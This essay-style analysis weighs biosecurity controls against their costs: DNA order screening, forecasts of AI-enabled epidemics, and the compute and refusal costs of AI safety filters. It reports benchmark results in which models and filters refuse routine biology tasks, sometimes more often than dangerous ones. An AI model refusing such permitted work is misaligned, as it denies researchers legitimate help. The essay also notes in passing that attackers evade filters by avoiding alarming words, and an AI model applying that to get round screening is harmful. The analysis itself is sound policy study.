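Neither response is possible with an open-weight model. If people expect chatbots to report them, some attackers will move to open models. People who only want to talk about violent thoughts may stop doing so, including some whom a chatbot could have persuaded to get help. Companies can limit this effect by reporting only after a person has reviewed the case, and by publishing how many users they report and why.

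### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from companies that send it by post. To screen an order, a company uses software to compare it with known dangerous sequences, and staff check the customer's identity and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA. False positives are easier to deal with in DNA orders than in chatbot conversations, because few people have a legitimate use for DNA from a very dangerous virus, and most of those who do work at institutions that the company can telephone.

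Some dangerous orders still get through screening. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The researchers knew how screening worked and had disguised their orders, so this was more like an expert testing a chatbot than a novice placing an order. Still, with a failure rate of 95 percent, screening at the time would hardly have slowed a capable attacker.

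AI can also help disguise an order. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening software did not reliably recognise them. They had warned the software's makers long before publishing and worked with them on a fix. The updated software caught on average about 97 percent of the altered versions that seemed most likely to still work. The study was done entirely on computers, so it did not establish how many of the altered proteins would have been dangerous.

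The repair resembles patching a jailbreak, but each try is riskier for the attacker than a jailbreak attempt because a DNA order normally comes with a name, a payment and a delivery address. Suppose 3 percent of dangerous orders get through, and half of all refusals lead to the customer's arrest. An attacker who keeps ordering until they succeed or are arrested would succeed only about 6 percent of the time. If companies cancel suspicious orders without reporting them, the same attacker will eventually succeed.

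Order screening has mostly been voluntary. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require suppliers to screen. The UK issued voluntary guidance for companies in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU, but it needs approval from the European Parliament and member governments to become law.

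### Is DNA a stronger chokepoint than information?

Once somebody publishes a set of instructions or an open-weight model, every later attacker can copy it for almost nothing, but DNA is a physical product, so each group that needs it has to get its own. Screening DNA orders also works regardless of which AI model the attacker used, if any.

Controls on DNA become more important as information gets easier to find. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a finding that leading AI models can accurately guide a user through producing live poliovirus from purchased DNA. If that is right, withholding the instructions is no longer a reliable barrier, but a supplier can still refuse the order. Active Site's trial did not test controls on purchases because it provided the materials.

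But DNA is only as strong a chokepoint as its least careful supplier. Suppose companies with 80 percent of the market screen their orders and catch 95 percent of the dangerous ones. Someone who picks a supplier at random gets through 24 percent of the time, but someone who knows which suppliers don't screen gets through every time. As in the simulation of border monitors, most of the benefit against an informed attacker comes from closing the last gap. This is a strong argument for making screening compulsory in every country with suppliers. The rules would also have to cover the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

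For a virus that attackers can't get from nature or steal from a laboratory, such as smallpox, DNA synthesis could become a much stronger chokepoint than information, but voluntary screening still leaves too many gaps. Synthesis may never become one for other weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, didn't need to order any DNA to work with anthrax and botulinum toxin, because both come from soil bacteria.

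## Weighing the risk removed against the cost

A law that made every DNA supplier screen its orders would cost the suppliers staff time and delay some honest customers. It would be worth having if it prevented more harm than that in an average year. Let Δp be the amount by which a control lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C everything the control costs in a year, including its side effects. The control is worth having if

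Δp × L > C

and it breaks even when the two sides are equal. If a control costs $1 billion a year and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the control has to lower the yearly probability by at least 0.1 percentage points. Whether it is partial makes no difference to the rule. A cheap control that stops a tenth of attempts can pass while an expensive one that stops nine-tenths fails.

### Homeland security after 2001

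Mueller and Stewart (*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, 2011) applied this rule to the extra $75 billion a year that American governments were spending on domestic security after September 11. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public removed half of the risk, and that the extra spending removed another 45 percent of the original risk. Dividing $75 billion by 45 percent of the loss from one attack gives the number of attacks per year that would have to happen without any of these measures for the extra spending to break even.

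| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Small bombing or shooting | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| London transport, 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | About 1 a year |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 6 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart describe the 1,667 as attacks that the measures would have to avert. If the measures were 45 percent effective, they would avert only 750 of these attacks, but that is two a day, and the conclusion that the spending was excessive still holds for attacks of this size.

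The conclusion is less secure in the bottom row. The break-even rate there, one nuclear attack every 30 years, is 3.3 percent a year, and Bunn's example put the risk at 3.4 percent. Someone who accepted Bunn's inputs and a $5 trillion loss could defend the whole $75 billion, provided it really removed 45 percent of the nuclear risk. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone so worried about nuclear terrorism should spend the money on preventing it. Most of the $75 billion went on protection against much smaller attacks.

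Individual programmes can be much better value than spending as a whole. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, looked at the $3 billion a year that the FBI spends on counterterrorism. That spending breaks even if it removes 90 percent of the risk and an attack on the scale of September 11 would otherwise happen at least once every 60 years. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much, but Mueller and Stewart judged their effect on the risk negligible. The cheapest measures also tend to come first. In a study of shopping centres that Mueller and Stewart cite, getting people to report suspicious packages cut the risk by 60 percent, while searching bags at the entrances cut it by 15 percent.

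### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

There are no past engineered epidemics to count, so the probability of one has to come from judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records on how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

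In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent with a package of safeguards. Developers had to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders.

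Parry and colleagues asked a similar question before and after people learned the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from AI. They also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage, and included accidental releases, which no chatbot filter would prevent. Among the 65 people who answered both times, the median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The fall reflects a change of opinion about the danger and doesn't measure how much any control would reduce it. The median could also rise again, since it was 0.7 percent when forecasts assumed a later trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

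Forecasters have underestimated AI on a virology test and overestimated its help in the laboratory. They also disagreed widely, and the middle half of the first answers Parry and colleagues received ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. A break-even calculation needs the average, which can be far from the median when answers vary this much. Someone who thought 0.005 percent and 1 percent were equally likely to be right should use about 0.5 percent.

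### What the package might be worth

If the annual chance of an epidemic fell from 1.5 percent to 0.4 percent, a drop of 1.1 percentage points, that would prevent 1,100 expected deaths a year at 100,000 deaths per epidemic. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, the benefit would be about $11 billion a year.

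But the two percentages come from different scenarios. The scenario with the safeguards started at 1.25 percent, so the comparable fall is 0.85 percentage points. The table shows the value of that reduction and repeats the calculation for a risk ten times lower and for deadlier epidemics.

| Fall in yearly risk | Deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths prevented a year | Value at $10 million a life |
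|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 points | 100,000 | 850 | $8.5 billion |
| 0.85 points | 2.5 million | 21,250 | $210 billion |
| 0.085 points | 100,000 | 85 | $0.85 billion |
| 0.085 points | 2.5 million | 2,125 | $21 billion |

The rows with 100,000 deaths are minimums, because the survey asked about epidemics that kill more than that. The 2.5 million figure is the central estimate of deaths in an epidemic that takes off, from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), which models attacks by individuals and very small groups. Righetti estimates that, without added safeguards, AI able to coach novices in both laboratory work and planning would raise the yearly risk from 0.15 percent to about 1.0 percent (90 percent range 0.15 to 13 percent). That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion at $8.75 million a life. Multiplying the central estimates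 would give 22,500 deaths, but the published total is lower, apparently because it comes from the medians of many simulations.

A package that costs $1 billion a year fails the test if the risk is ten times lower than the experts thought and the epidemic kills only 100,000 people, but it passes easily in the other three rows. The size of the epidemic therefore matters as much as its probability, though people argue about it much less.

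None of these sums can be credited to a single control. Suppose model safeguards alone would halve the 1.25 percent risk and DNA screening alone would cut it by 36 percent. Together they would reduce it to 0.4 percent, removing 0.85 percentage points. The safeguards would remove 0.625 points if counted first and 0.4 if counted second, while screening would remove 0.45 or 0.225. Adding what each would remove alone gives 1.075 points, more than they remove together.

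Other parts of the package depend on each other. Jailbreak protection on closed models does little if equally capable open models are available, so a company that strengthens its own filters can't claim $8.5 billion of benefit, or even a third of it. The requirement to keep weights private may be the most expensive part. If losing open models cost their users $10 billion a year in work they could no longer do, that loss would exceed the minimum benefit of the whole package.

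### Violence, lost bank accounts and road deaths

Controls can harm people who were never their target, and that harm counts against them. After President Felipe Calderón sent the Mexican army against the drug cartels at the end of 2006, murders in Mexico rose from about 9,000 in 2007 to 27,000 in 2011. The economist Melissa Dell tested whether crackdowns were responsible by comparing towns where Calderón's party narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. Drug-related killings rose sharply after the narrow wins, largely because rival groups fought over territory when the police weakened the group that held it.

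Enforcement also gives traffickers a reason to bribe officials. In 2023 a New York jury convicted Calderón's security minister, Genaro García Luna, of taking millions of dollars from the Sinaloa cartel. Part of this violence and corruption comes from the ban on drugs and would exist even with much less policing, but Dell's comparison suggests that extra enforcement adds to it. The people killed in the American boat strikes since 2025 also count among the harms of enforcement.

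Financial controls do less visible damage. A bank earns little from a charity or a small money-transfer company and risks a large fine if a payment reaches terrorists, so it may close the account. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, though a court order kept it open for a while. Somalis abroad were then sending home about $1.3 billion a year. If such closures raised the cost of sending money by 5 percent of the amount sent, Somali families would lose $65 million a year.

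Airport security has probably caused road deaths, because longer queues lead some passengers to drive short distances instead of flying, and driving is far more dangerous. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate of 500 extra road deaths a year in the United States. By comparison, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people there in the twelve years after September 11. The security may still have been worthwhile, because it may have prevented a much larger attack, but that judgment should take the road deaths into account.

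### Computing costs and refused biologists

Filters on AI models use computing power on every question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company's filters for biological weapons make up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. At 5 percent, a company that spends $10 billion a year on running models would spend $500 million of it on filters. That is small compared with $8.5 billion, but it is more than half the entire package's benefit in the table's least favourable row.

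Refusing legitimate biology questions may be a bigger drawback, and two tests from July 2026 give very different impressions of how often it happens. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 expert-written questions, 398 that models should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that they should answer. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions. The strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 76.3 percent of them and refused 96.4 percent of the dangerous ones. The harmless questions it refused were mainly borderline, such as general ones about virology or the history of bioweapons, so a typical biology student would meet far fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

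*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole tasks instead of single questions. Sixty-one were routine tasks adapted from published research, and 46 had a danger hidden in the attached data. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the dangerous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had examined the data. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4 percent.

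The comparison makes the filters look somewhat worse than they are. The routine tasks were full of alarming words like "pathogen", while the testers wrote the dangerous ones to avoid such words. But real attackers can avoid those words too. Long tasks also give a filter more chances to interrupt. If each of twenty steps has an independent 2 percent chance of triggering a refusal, about a third of the tasks will fail. A model could therefore do very well on single questions and still be unreliable for research.

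A filter can become stricter without refusing more harmless work. Between May and July 2026, the share of BioTIER's dangerous questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, with almost no change in how many harmless ones it answered. A badly designed filter can both miss threats and block legitimate work. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a test of six freely available filters, in which the best caught 76 percent of the threats but blocked 55 percent of the legitimate tasks.

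To compare refusals with deaths prevented, someone has to estimate what the refusals cost, and refusal rates alone don't show that, as Reflection points out about its own results. If 100,000 biologists each lost an hour a week, at $60 an hour, the cost would be about $300 million a year. Delays to new treatments could cost far more. *RefusalBench* (2026) calls it an open question whether strict filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly delay legitimate research.

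### False confidence and other uses of the money

A control can raise the risk if people rely on it too much. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 percent and a filter cuts it to 0.8 percent. If a government then cancels a disease-detection programme that would have cut the risk to 0.7 percent alone, the country faces a higher risk than it would have without the filter.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives several reasons not to rely too much on a good test result. Even the four best models answered most of the dangerous questions on one topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not identify. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on dangerous questions fell by 15 points between May and July, so a reassuring result can be out of date within weeks. No open-weight model refused even half of the dangerous questions, and the paper concludes that the best safeguards offer "little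 practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

Money spent on a control also can't be spent on anything else. Mueller and Stewart cite a group of experts, assembled by the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, who estimated that $2 billion could save more than 1.5 million lives, a million of them through wider childhood immunisation. That is about $1,300 per life saved. A package of safeguards that cost $2 billion a year and prevented 850 deaths would cost $2.4 million per life saved. It would easily pass the break-even test but still be a far worse use of the money.

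Whether this is a real cost depends on who pays. An AI company that switched off its filters would not spend the savings on measles vaccines, but a health ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between interdiction and other programs. The closest alternatives are early detection of new diseases and faster vaccine development, which also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents.

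### Can a large enough loss justify any control?

If a control lowers the risk at all, a large enough loss will make Δp × L greater than C, whatever the control costs. It seems to follow that any control is worth having when civilisation is at stake, and officials sometimes talk as if they believed this. In 2008 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Michael Chertoff, called the struggle against terrorism a "significant existential" one. Mueller and Stewart complain that such language stops people from weighing costs at all.

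Jones's paper shows how much spending an extreme risk can justify. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. In Jones's model of extinction risk from AI, the best policy under the main assumptions is to spend 15.8 percent of national income on reducing the risk every year for a decade, even if future generations are given no weight.

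Yet in the same model, the right amount to spend is sometimes zero. In the model's simplest form, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, which give a ratio of 1.8 percent. An effectiveness of 0.01 means that spending 1 percent more cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. If spending has no effect on the risk, its effectiveness is zero, so the ratio should also be zero, however large the loss.

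This method puts a finite value even on extinction, because eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion. A control that costs $1 billion a year is then worth it only if it cuts the yearly risk of extinction by at least 1 in 80 million. Counting everyone who might live in the future would make that threshold far lower. But nobody can estimate such small changes in risk, or tell whether an identity check on a chatbot makes extinction one in a trillion less likely or one in a trillion more likely.

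When the potential loss is huge, it is more important to know whether a control reduces the risk, because a control that backfires does proportionally more harm. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, objects that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite." Withholding a biology model might stop an attacker, or it might delay the vaccine for the next natural pandemic. If an attack and a delayed vaccine could each lead to ten million deaths, the decision has to rest on the probabilities.

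Ignoring probability also makes it impossible to set priorities. Mueller and Stewart report that the Department of Homeland Security often gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. A target that nobody would attack could score 80 and rank above one that scored 60 even though terrorists were certain to attack it. Multiplying the likelihood by the loss would have given the first target zero.

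A better argument for spending more than the break-even rule allows is risk aversion. People pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because losing a house is worse than paying many small premiums. A society might reasonably do the same to prevent a catastrophe from which it might never recover, though Mueller and Stewart think governments should be roughly neutral about risk. Even a cautious government that gave a catastrophe three times its ordinary weight would pay at most $25.5 billion a year for the package that prevents 850 deaths, and still nothing for a filter that every attacker can avoid by downloading another model.
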